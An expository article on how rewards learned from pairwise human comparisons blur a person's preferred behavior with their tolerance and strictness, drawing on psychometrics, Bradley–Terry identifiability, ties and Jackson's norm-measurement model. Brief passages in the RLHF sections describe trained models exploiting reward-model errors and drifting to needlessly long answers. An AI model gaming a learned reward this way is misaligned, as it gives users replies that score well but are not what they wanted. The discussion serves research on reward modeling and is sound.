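# Separating preferred behavior from tolerance for deviation in learned reward signals

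## Preferred point, tolerated range and strictness

Developers of AI language models usually finish training with a reward learned from human judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply, and the developers train the first model to write replies that score well. This way, no one has to write down what a good reply is. But the method reduces a lot of opinion to a simple signal, which may mix what people want most with how much they mind getting something else.

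Two reviewers who judge replies to the same kind of request may both want 200 words but differ in strictness. The tolerant reviewer accepts anything from 100 to 300 words, while the strict reviewer objects to anything under 180 or over 220. If each sees a 200-word reply and a 400-word reply that are equally good in every other way, both choose the shorter one. The reviewers can't be distinguished from that choice alone, though a writer who worked for them would soon learn to treat them differently.

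### Approval curves

A *behavior dimension* is one measurable way in which replies differ, such as bluntness, caution or, in this example, length. A person's *approval curve* plots their approval or disapproval on the vertical axis against the behavior dimension on the horizontal axis. (Jackson's model of social norms, discussed later, uses the same kind of plot.) The *preferred point* is the position on the horizontal axis where approval is highest, which is 200 words for both reviewers. The *tolerated range* is the stretch that the person accepts without objection, and it is 200 words wide for the tolerant reviewer and 40 for the strict one. *Strictness* is how fast approval falls as behavior moves away from the preferred point or out of the tolerated range, shown by the steepness of the curve's sides.

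Range and steepness can vary separately. A third reviewer might accept 100 to 300 words, as the tolerant reviewer does, but treat 320 as worthless because the text has to fit a printed box.

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has older names for the same features. The preferred point is the ideal point, and the tolerated range is the latitude of acceptance, which the social psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland defined in 1961 as the range of positions on an issue that a person finds acceptable, including the most acceptable one. Johnson and Junker (2003), in *Using Data Augmentation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo...*, make this exact for attitude surveys. In their models the chance P that a respondent endorses a statement is highest when the two sit at the same place on a scale, and it falls off on both sides. The location m is where P peaks, or the midpoint if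 the top is flat. The latitude is the greatest distance one can go to either side while P stays within a chosen margin ε of its peak:

δ* = max { δ : min[P(m − δ), P(m + δ)] ≥ P(m) − ε }

Their curve describes one statement across possible respondents, whereas a reviewer's curve describes one person across possible replies. In the 2002 note *Hyperbolic cosine unfolding quasi-Rasch model*, Luo instead sets the cutoffs at the two points where agreeing and disagreeing are equally likely, and defines the latitude as half the distance between them. The two rules can give different widths for the same curve, so a figure for someone's tolerance means little without knowing which cutoff was used.

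Luo also explains that a plain "no" is ambiguous on such a scale. A person who disagrees with "I owe a lot to my parents" may feel that they owe their parents either little or everything. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a reply for its length may have found it too short or too long.

Two simple formulas cover most of what follows. Write b for the position of a reply on the dimension and m for the preferred point. The first curve is quadratic:

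A(b) = −k(b − m)²

Here k is the strictness. The second is a flat band with sloping sides:

A(b) = −s · max(0, |b − m| − w)

Here w is half the width of the tolerated range and s is the slope outside it. With their signs flipped, both functions are standard penalties for fitting data. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* lists them and calls the second "deadzone-linear".

The quadratic uses a single number, k, to set both the tolerated range and the strictness, since it has no edge where objections start. To find the range, one has to choose a level of disapproval that counts as an objection. Manufacturing engineers have long worked in the other direction, starting with a tolerance and calculating k. Genichi Taguchi used the quadratic to put a price on parts that miss their target. *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*,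 by Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues, gives the example of a resistor with a target of 5 ohms and a tolerance of 0.10 ohms either way. If a resistor at the limit causes a loss of $0.30, then k = 0.30 / 0.10², or $30 per square ohm. A tighter tolerance with the same loss at its limit would raise k and leave the target at 5 ohms.

The same calculation works for the reviewers. If one unit of disapproval marks the edge of each tolerated range, the tolerant reviewer has k = 1/100² = 0.0001 and the strict reviewer has k = 1/20² = 0.0025, which is 25 times as much. For the flat band, both reviewers can have the same slope, s = 0.01 per word, with only the width differing.

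| Reply length | Quadratic, tolerant | Quadratic, strict | Flat band, tolerant | Flat band, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 words | −0.04 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 words | −1 | −25 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 400 words | −4 | −100 | −1 | −1.8 |

All four curves are at their highest at 200 words and lower at 400, so they predict the same choice between those two lengths.

The two curves differ inside the tolerated range. On the quadratic, the tolerant reviewer likes 260 words slightly less than 200, while on the flat band the reviewer likes both equally. Taguchi argued for the quadratic on the grounds that quality does not change abruptly at a specification limit. Maghsoodloo and colleagues give the example of resistors of 5.099 and 5.101 ohms, which can hardly differ in quality although only one of them passes. This is a good argument against a sudden drop at the edge, but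 a weaker one against the flat band, whose sides start from zero at the edge and slope down. Finding which curve fits a given person takes data, and the true curve may well be lopsided, since a reply that is 80 words too short can annoy people more than one that is 80 words too long.

Two other things can look like a wide tolerated range. One is *disagreement*, or differences between people's approval curves. Suppose five reviewers accept lengths of 100–140, 140–180, 180–220, 220–260 and 260–300 words, respectively. At least one reviewer accepts each length from 100 to 300, so the pooled data might look as if they came from a single reviewer who accepts the whole range, even though each of the five rejects most of it.

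The other is *judgment noise*, or inconsistency in one person's answers to the same question. A strict reviewer in a hurry may pass a 240-word reply on Monday and reject it on Tuesday, so their average approval over many such days falls gradually even where their real opinion drops steeply. The psychologist Clyde Coombs did not allow for noise in the "unfolding" method he proposed in 1964, in which a person endorses every statement within a fixed distance of their own position and none beyond it. Johnson and Junker find this too restrictive. With four statements in order, it permits at most 11 of the 16 possible patterns of answers, because nobody may reject a statement that lies between two they accept. Later researchers turned to models in which distance changes only the probability of a yes.

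### From choices to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good replies written by people, so that it can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to a prompt x and picks one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious, and the choice alone does not show how much each of these qualities counted.

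The developers then fit a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgments that gives each reply a score r(x, y). Typically they take a language model, remove its final output layer and put in one that produces a single number. To connect scores with choices they assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of choosing one reply over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

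P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

where yᵢ⁺ is the reply the person chose in pair i and yᵢ⁻ the one they passed over. A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the sum inside this average. If the chosen reply is ahead by 2 the pair adds only 0.13, and if it is behind by 2 it adds 2.13, so most of the pressure comes from pairs that the reward model still ranks wrongly.

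The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and no particular score marks where acceptable replies begin. Besides choices, researchers can ask people for acceptability labels or preference strength. An *acceptability label* is a judgment of a single reply against a fixed standard, such as "good enough" or "not acceptable". *Preference strength* is how much a person prefers one reply to another. Some researchers also train a *distributional reward model*, which gives a spread of possible scores for a reply instead of one number. This spread is different from a tolerated range because it describes a single reply, not a range of replies.

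Bradley–Terry is a convenient simplification. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that it assumes preferences depend only on score differences and are consistent (if a person tends to prefer A to B and B to C, they will tend to prefer A to C), and that real preferences violate both assumptions. The basic version also gives everyone the same scores. Liu and colleagues describe a common repair, which multiplies the score gap by a number β for each person, so that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ becomes σ(β(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))). With a large β, a person's choices follow the scores closely, and with β near zero, they are close to coin flips. This accounts for differences in judgment noise but not for differences in people's preferred points, because a positive β changes the size of the gap and never reverses it.

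In the last stage the developers train the starting model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from where it began. They look for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of replies have moved, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited set of replies and can be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones. Without it, training may find text that scores well by exploiting those errors. For a fixed reward the ideal solution has a simple form:

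π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)

The best solution multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. A high penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Without the penalty, as Raheja and Pochhi note, the best solution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply. In practice nobody can list every possible reply, so developers approach the solution by sampling replies, scoring them and adjusting the model step by step. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly, but uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

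### What the question is

A scalar score can represent any approval curve, including both its preferred point and its tolerance, though people sometimes assume that one number per reply can't hold both. Scores can vary from reply to reply in any pattern. A reward model could give every reply of b words exactly −k(b − m)², where m is the preferred length and k is the strictness. It could also give the same score across a range of lengths, or use a lopsided curve that drops sharply on one side.

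It is uncertain whether the data determine the curve's shape and whether training then uses that shape. A feature of the curve is *identifiable* if one could in principle recover it from unlimited data of a given kind. If a feature is not identifiable, more data of the same kind cannot settle it, and the value in the reward model comes from the model's assumptions. In Zhao's example, a rater comparing two answers to a medical question chooses the more cautious one over a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. The choice does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would compare two longer answers.

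Even the preferred point can be lost this way. In another of Zhao's examples, annotators often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones omit qualifications. The reward model learns length as a predictor of preference, and training then produces needlessly long answers. The comparisons come mostly from the rising side of the approval curve, and the fitted score keeps rising at lengths where the annotators' approval would fall.

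If a model could write exactly 200 words every time without making its replies worse in other ways, it could satisfy both reviewers without knowing which one was stricter. Strictness matters when length conflicts with something else people want, when the model might miss its target, or when the drift penalty keeps training from reaching the highest-scoring reply. A later section derives the effect on the trained model.

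## What pairwise choices can and cannot reveal

A single choice between a 200-word and a 400-word reply doesn't show whether a reviewer is tolerant or strict. A larger set of comparisons gives more information because people choose inconsistently, and how often they pick one reply over another depends on how much more they approve of it. Those rates are enough to find a reviewer's preferred point, but not to separate how strict the reviewer is from how consistently they choose.

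### Strictness and consistency

Suppose a reviewer has the quadratic approval curve A(b) = −k(b − m)² and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the gap in approval multiplied by their consistency β. For a reply of b₁ words against one of b₂ words,

log-odds of choosing b₁ = β[A(b₁) − A(b₂)] = βk(b₂ − b₁)(b₁ + b₂ − 2m)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing b₁ divided by the chance of choosing b₂, so zero means an even split.

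Suppose the preferred length m is 200 words and βk = 1/5000. When the reviewer compares a 150-word reply with a 300-word one, the log-odds of choosing the shorter reply are 150 × 50 / 5000 = 1.5, so the reviewer picks it 82% of the time. For 100 words against 250, the log-odds are −1.5, and the reviewer picks the shorter reply 18% of the time. For 150 against 250, both replies are 50 words from m, and the reviewer picks each half the time. Whatever the value of βk, the reviewer's usual choice switches from the longer reply to the shorter one when the midpoint of the pair rises above m.

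Two such rates are enough to solve for m and βk. Dividing the log-odds by the difference in length gives 0.01 for the pair whose lengths sum to 450 and −0.01 for the pair whose lengths sum to 350. The line through these two points crosses zero at 2m = 400 and has slope βk = 1/5000.

More comparisons would improve the estimate of the product βk, but they could not separate a reviewer's consistency β from their strictness k, because the two always appear multiplied together. A reviewer with k = 0.0002 and β = 1 picks 150 words over 300 in 82% of cases. The tolerant reviewer of the previous section (k = 0.0001) would do the same if β were 2, and so would the strict one (k = 0.0025) if β were 0.08. With these values, all three would choose at identical rates on every pair of lengths.

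Researchers who model consumer and travel choices have known of this problem for decades. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose explain that such models estimate only the product of a person's consistency and their sensitivity to things like time and cost. Several groups had added a separate random term for consistency and found that their models fitted better. Hess and Rose argue that the term only made the assumed spread of sensitivities more flexible, so the better fit is not evidence that it measures consistency. The 2025 paper *Blind Inverse Game Theory* describes the same ambiguity in games, where a rational player with little at stake looks like an irrational player with a lot at stake.

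Even the product can be estimated only because people choose inconsistently. A perfectly consistent reviewer would choose 150 words over 300 every time, for any k above zero. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this loss of information with a gamble. A safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has even chances of winning a prize or losing 10 points. A perfectly consistent judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 points or 11, even though the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

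Estimating the preferred point requires weaker assumptions than estimating strictness. The midpoint rule needs a symmetrical curve, but on any curve with a single peak, a reviewer tends to choose the longer of two replies when both are below the peak and the shorter when both are above it. Pairs close to the peak can therefore locate it without any assumption about β or k, but they require many answers. In the example, the reviewer would choose 200 words over 190 only 50.5% of the time, and it would take tens of thousands of answers to distinguish that from an even split. Wider pairs need fewer answers but rely more on the assumed shape. If every pair lies on the rising side, the location of the peak is an extrapolation.

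### Lost levels and scales

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes no choice, as Zhao proves, and this hides the edge of the tolerated range. For the tolerant reviewer, with k = 0.0001, adding 1 makes approval positive between 100 and 300 words, and adding 4 makes it positive all the way from 0 to 400. If positive approval means "acceptable", these two curves describe people with very different tolerated ranges who choose identically. (A later section finds the same cancellation in psychometric models that give the tolerated range its own parameter.)

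Losing this constant is harmless while a model has to write exactly one reply to each prompt, because the constant raises all the candidates equally. It matters once the system has another option, such as declining to answer or drafting again. Knox and colleagues show how much harm a wrong constant can do in tasks of variable length. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and loses a point for each step, so the best plan is to get there quickly. Changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 preserves every preference between equally long stretches of behavior, but the best plan is now to avoid the goal and keep walking.

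Adding an option to the comparison can set the reward's zero point. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) defines the reward as the log-odds of choosing a reply over an "outside option" that stands for rejecting it, so a positive score means the reply is acceptable and a negative score means it is not. Acceptability labels can serve a similar purpose. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses two such labels with different thresholds to set the scale as well as the zero point. A later section covers this method.

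The scale is a problem of its own, because noise can differ between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ as

σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / q(x))

where q(x) is the amount of noise at prompt x. Doubling both q and the reward gaps at one prompt leaves all its choice probabilities unchanged. Suppose a reviewer picks the shorter reply 82% of the time for a medical question and 60% of the time for a poem. They may be less strict about the length of poems, or they may just find poems harder to judge.

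Khorasani and colleagues work out when known margins would reveal q. A margin is an amount of reward subtracted from the gap, so that each comparison has the value t = (gap − margin)/q. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a margin of 1. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the gaps cancel in t(AB) + t(BC) − t(AC). The margins leave 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the total is −1/q, which gives q. With margins of 1, 1 and 2, the margins cancel too and q stays unknown. In general, the method fails exactly when each reply can be assigned a number so that every margin is the difference between the numbers for the two replies compared.

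The theorem assumes that the values of t are known, but people supply only choices, and real datasets rarely contain such loops. Khorasani and colleagues checked HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two preference datasets released by Nvidia. In the training data, all but one of HelpSteer2's 6,765 prompts had only one pair of distinct replies, as did 97% of HelpSteer3's 22,756. Excluding records that compare a reply with itself, the condition held at no prompt in HelpSteer2 and at 12 in HelpSteer3. One pair is also not enough to solve for m and βk at a prompt, so estimating an approval curve from such data requires assuming that its shape carries over from other prompts.

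### One answer per pair

The calculations so far assume that the choice rates are known, but a single answer shows only which reply the reviewer chose. A reviewer who prefers 150 words to 300 in 82% of cases will choose the longer reply almost one time in five, and a dataset with one answer per pair then records the opposite of their usual preference. Reward models are therefore trained on answers pooled from many prompts and people. Pooling mixes judgment noise with disagreement, since a rate of 50% can occur because everyone is guessing or because half the reviewers firmly prefer one reply and half firmly prefer the other.

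Asking the same people again separates these two cases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one reply used stored personal information and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs (68%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and some of the mismatches may come from people who switched to "about the same".

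Even so, repeating each comparison once doesn't show whether people are equally certain about every pair. If every pair were an 80–20 choice, two independent answers would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Agreement would also be 68% if people were certain about 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires several repeats of each pair. No number of repeats can separate strictness from consistency, because repeats only improve the estimate of each comparison's log-odds, which contain the product βk.

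### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

All this assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. They define the *conditional preference distribution*, the chance that y wins given that someone compared it with y′:

ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

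Here P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a record drawn from the dataset shows y beating y′ at prompt x. This distribution is all the preference information the comparisons contain. The tolerant reviewer with β = 2 and the strict one with β = 0.08 produce the same distribution for any two lengths, so a larger reward model or a better loss function would not help distinguish them.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model can match the conditional preference distribution exactly when each reply has a positive number h(x, y) such that

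P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

For a set of scores to reproduce the choice rates, the odds have to multiply. If people prefer reply A to reply B by 3 to 1 and B to reply C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If they preferred A to C only 75% of the time, the ranking would be the same, but no set of scores would reproduce all three rates.

Bradley–Terry is guaranteed to fit if, for each prompt, the winning and losing replies come independently from two distributions. The correct score is then the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Conversely, whenever Bradley–Terry fits, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same choice rates. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong dependence between the replies is a warning sign, for instance when someone makes the winning reply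 by editing the losing one. This matters for studying length, because editing is the obvious way to make two replies that differ only in length. But dependence doesn't prove a misfit, since people may still judge edited pairs at rates that multiply as the model requires.

When no Bradley–Terry model fits the choices exactly, training finds the one with the closest choice rates, measuring distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. The fitted curve therefore depends partly on which pairs the developers collected. If they compared mostly very long replies, errors near the preferred length have little effect on the fit.

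Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two sets of choice rates. The first fits a Bradley–Terry model, and the second was altered so that it does not fit but has the same closest Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came near the same target in both cases, but the predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. More data would have reduced the sampling error but not the misfit.

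Pukdee and colleagues also find that the comparisons have to link the replies well. If reviewers compare short replies only with short ones and long replies only with long ones, the data doesn't show how the two groups compare, and the preferred point may be in either. They trained reward models on four real datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection. The model trained on SHP, a dataset whose comparisons linked the test replies well, reached 78.4% accuracy. The models trained on two datasets more focused on safety reached 74.0% and 74.8%, despite larger score gaps between replies. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82.2%.

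### Ties

On the flat-band curve, the tolerant reviewer approves equally of every length from 100 to 300 words, so a forced choice between 150 and 250 is a guess. In principle, comparisons can therefore reveal the edges of a perfectly flat range, where the reviewer stops guessing and starts to prefer one length over another. This requires enough repeated answers to tell a 50% choice rate from, say, 55%. Comparisons cannot show that the lengths inside the range are acceptable, because a reviewer who disliked them all equally would also guess.

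Letting people answer "no preference" makes indifference much easier to see, and they use the option often. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, reports them in 29.4% of the human-judged conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments that passed the study's quality checks were ties. Yet developers commonly discard tied pairs, which are among the most useful for learning a tolerated range. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the developers of Llama 3, who kept pairs with a clearly better reply and discarded pairs of similar ones.

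A tie can mean that both replies are within the tolerated range, that they miss the preferred point by equal amounts on opposite sides, or that the reviewer could not see a difference. The strict reviewer, for example, might well call replies of 100 and 300 words a tie because they are equally bad.

The usual model of ties, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, covers only differences too small to notice. It subtracts a threshold α from the score gap Δ, so the chance of preferring y₁ is σ(Δ − α), the chance of preferring y₂ is σ(−Δ − α), and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The threshold applies anywhere on the approval curve, including between two bad replies, so a fitted α is not the width of a tolerated range.

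Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use this model to show what happens when annotators who see a tie have to choose anyway. They assume that such annotators guess, so each reply gets half of the ties. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit then learns the gap

Δ̂ = Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))], where θ = e^α

With θ = 3, two equally good replies tie half the time. A true gap of 1 is then estimated as 0.77, and a true gap of 3 as 2.54. The shortfall is at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ), or 0.51 here, but it is proportionally largest for small gaps, at close to 25%. Replies near the preferred point typically have small gaps between them, so the learned curve is too flat overall, and most flattened relative to the true curve around its peak. A reviewer with a sharp preference could therefore appear to tolerate a wider range than they do.

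The distorted gaps are also not quite additive. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, forced choices imply a gap of 0.77 for each neighboring pair but 1.61, rather than 1.54, between A and C. Bradley–Terry requires the odds to multiply, which means the gaps must add, so it cannot fit all three pairs exactly. The fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

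Liu, Ge and Zhu correct for this during training by solving the equation for the true gap. On a standard dataset without ties, the correction with θ = 5 raised a small model's accuracy in predicting choices from 53.3% to 60.4%. But they had to pick θ themselves, without human-labeled ties to check it against. The number of ties reported also depended heavily on the judge. When they asked two language models to mark ties in the same dataset of over 160,000 pairs, one marked 847 and the other 3,553.

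Chen and colleagues compared ways of training on ties in translation and summarization. Performance fell when they treated near-ties as wins for one reply in ordinary direct preference optimization. Using a preference model that allows for ties avoided this drop. With both methods, training on ties kept the model closer to its starting point, as one would expect if a tie is a reason not to change the model. But they identified ties with automatic scores, so the experiments show that training can use ties, not that these ties match human indifference.

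### The case for constant noise

People who rely on ordinary comparisons can reasonably answer the problem of the product βk by pointing out that only relative strictness matters when length conflicts with something else, such as how many extra words are as bad as one extra point of caution. If β is constant, it cancels out of any such ratio.

Suppose approval falls by k_L times the squared error in length plus k_C times the squared error in caution. One reply has the right caution but is 50 words too long, and another has the right length but is 2 points too cautious on a ten-point scale. If a reviewer splits evenly between them, then 2500k_L = 4k_C, so k_C = 625k_L, and being one point too cautious is as bad as being 25 words too long. This result doesn't depend on β, because the gap in approval is zero and multiplying it by β leaves it at zero. It also holds when noise differs from pair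 to pair, as long as the noise favors neither reply. By contrast, estimating k_L from pairs that differ only in length and k_C from pairs that differ only in caution works only if β is the same for both sets.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states when choices reveal both the relative weights and the noise level for a reward that is a weighted sum of several qualities. Choices depend only on the ratio of the weights to the noise. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 fixes both, provided that the pairs vary in enough different ways. If the longer reply in every pair is also more cautious, and the difference in caution is always proportional to the difference in length, the choices cannot separate the weights on those two qualities.

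The weights add up to 1 by convention, so someone strict about everything would get the same weights as someone relaxed about everything. This hardly matters when training a model on one person's judgments of one kind of prompt, because the overall scale of the reward matters only relative to the drift penalty, and developers set the strength of that penalty themselves. It does matter when a single penalty strength has to serve many people and prompts.

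The assumption that noise is constant across people looks doubtful. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated reliability scores from 0.479 to 0.699 for HelpSteer2's small group of annotators. Some of that spread may reflect unusual taste rather than carelessness. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) assumes that all workers share one set of rewards and estimates how consistently each worker follows them, where 1 means following them, 0 means guessing and −1 means choosing against them. If two workers had the same preferred point but different strictness, this model would give the stricter one a higher consistency estimate.

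The noise in one person's choices also varies. An annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others, as Liu and colleagues note in the survey that supplied the β used here. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical annotator routinely treats similar prompts inconsistently.

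The most direct test concerns trade-offs, which the defense relies on. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, studied choices between goods with several attributes, between lotteries, and between payments at different times. In one example, a phone plan at $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 plus $4.45, because the second saves five cents a month but costs a dollar more per gigabyte. Replacing the first plan with one at $32 plus $1.60 makes the choice much harder. Participants who faced the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer when the trade-offs were most complex than when they were least complex. Closeness to indifference did not fully explain the difference.

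These were not judgments of chatbot replies, but there is little reason to expect weighing caution against length to be easier than comparing phone plans. A fit that assumes one β for all pairs would then misestimate how sharply people respond to trade-offs. Its estimate of the point where people split evenly is less likely to be wrong. In Shubatt and Yang's model, difficulty makes choices between two options noisier without biasing them, so the exchange rate of 25 words per point would still hold, though finding it would take more answers.

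A systematic bias toward one reply would do more damage. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets both the noise and a "default" vary from pair to pair. A default is a leaning unrelated to the reward, such as a skimming reader's tendency to pick whichever reply looks more thorough. With unrestricted defaults, any set of rewards can explain any choice rates, however much data there is. If there are no defaults but the noise can still vary by pair, the data reveal only which reply in each pair is better. A later section covers the theorem on what such rankings leave out.

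So the defense holds best for estimates of how much of one behavior dimension a person would trade for another, when those estimates come from trade-off pairs with a nearly even split and some check for default choices, such as swapping the order of the replies. It is weak for claims that one person is stricter than another, or that the same person is stricter on one kind of prompt than on another.

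| Quantity | Do choices identify it? | What extra data would help |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred point | Yes, if the pairs lie on both sides of it | More pairs near the peak |
| Strictness × consistency (βk) | Yes, if the assumed curve and Bradley–Terry hold | Repeated choices, and several linked pairs per prompt |
| Strictness alone | No | Repeated approval ratings on a fixed scale, where the averages trace the curve and the scatter shows the noise |
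| One person's relative strictness on two dimensions | Yes, with constant noise, or from even splits if noise is unbiased | Pairs that trade one dimension against the other |
| Relative strictness of two people, or on two prompts | Only if noise is equal | Approval ratings on a scale that keeps its meaning across people and prompts |
| Edge between acceptable and unacceptable | No | Acceptability labels, or an option to reject the reply |
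| Width of a flat tolerated range | In principle, as a run of coin flips | A "no preference" option, plus acceptability labels |
| Judgment noise, as opposed to disagreement | Not from one answer per pair | Several repeats by the same person |

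## Collecting approval across a whole range of behavior

A more direct method than comparing pairs is to show people a series of replies spanning a behavior dimension and ask how much they approve of each. Social psychologists have worked this way since the 1950s, at first to study workplace norms.

The idea of measuring conformity by degrees dates back to at least 1939, when Allport objected in *Rule and Custom as Individual Variation of Behavior Distributed Upon a Continuum* that sociologists treated customs as all or nothing. In their view, for example, men either removed their hats when they greeted women or did not. In a sample of real greetings, 26% of the men removed their hats, 18% did nothing with them, and the rest made some other gesture. These counts don't show how much anyone would have minded a different gesture.

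Jay Jackson's *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles* (1963) defines a norm as the approval or disapproval that a group would give to each step along one behavior dimension in a given situation. Jackson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, called this the *return potential model* because approval is what a person could get back from others for an act that has not happened yet.

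A researcher describes a situation and the person acting in it, then lists several actions that person might take, in order along the dimension. Each respondent rates every action on a nine-point scale from "approve highly" to "disapprove highly", with indifference in the middle. The researcher plots the mean rating for each action to get the group's approval curve.

Jackson used this method to study authority in four state mental hospitals. In one situation, a patient whose wife is visiting asks the staff psychiatrist for three days' leave to go home with her. Respondents rated six possible responses, each more authoritative than the last. The same six levels of authority suited all 59 situations, so Jackson could compare the curves directly. Staff of every rank, from attendants to superintendents, rated 42 of the situations in about an hour, or 14 seconds per rating. The most approved level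 of authority differed between hospitals, groups of staff and kinds of problem.

In two offices of a telephone company, Jackson used a different dimension of behavior for each question. One question covered how often a "service representative" overstayed her lunch and relief breaks, with steps from hardly ever to almost always. Jackson then compared each employee's curve with the supervisors' average curve by summing the squared differences. Over many situations, the employees as a group saw the job much as the supervisors did, but individual employees varied considerably.

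Ratings like these supply the zero point that comparisons lack, and repeating them separates judgment noise from strictness. But people may use the rating scale differently. If one person saves "disapprove highly" for disasters and another uses it for anything irritating, their curves will differ in steepness even if both people feel the same about the behavior.

### Five measures of a norm

Suppose three raters judge replies of five lengths to the same question. The ratings run from −4 (disapprove highly) to +4 (approve highly), with 0 for indifference.

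| Reply length | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| 200 words | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 300 words | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 400 words | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| 500 words | −1 | −4 | −1 | −2 |

The *point of maximum return* is the step where the mean curve is highest, which is 200 words here. It is the group's version of a preferred point. Raters A and B also prefer 200 words, while C prefers 300.

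The *range of tolerable behavior* is the part of the dimension that the group approves. Straight lines between the means cross zero at 125 and 367 words, so the range is 242 words wide. Jackson tried measuring the range as a length, as a share of the whole dimension, and as the area under the approved part of the curve. All three measures depended on the units and limits of the scales, and he eventually used the range only for description. The problem is smaller for word count, which has a natural unit. On a scale from "very gentle" to "very blunt", the width depends on how finely someone divided the middle.

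*Intensity* is the average height of the mean curve above or below indifference, ignoring the sign:

intensity = (1 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.8

Jackson read intensity as how much the group cares. It measures how far approval is from zero and is easily mistaken for strictness, which is how sharply approval changes with length. A group that gave +3 to every length would have an intensity of 3 and no strictness, because reply length wouldn't matter to them. Another group might go from +1 at 300 words to −1 at 310 and stay there, which would make it very strict with an intensity of only 1. Strictness has to be measured from differences between neighboring steps. In the table, for example, mean approval falls by 1 point between 200 and 300 words and by 3 points between 300 and 400.

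The *potential return difference* adds up the approval on the curve and subtracts the disapproval:

(3 + 2) − (1 + 1 + 2) = +1

A positive value suggests that the group steers people more by reward, and a negative one that it relies more on punishment.

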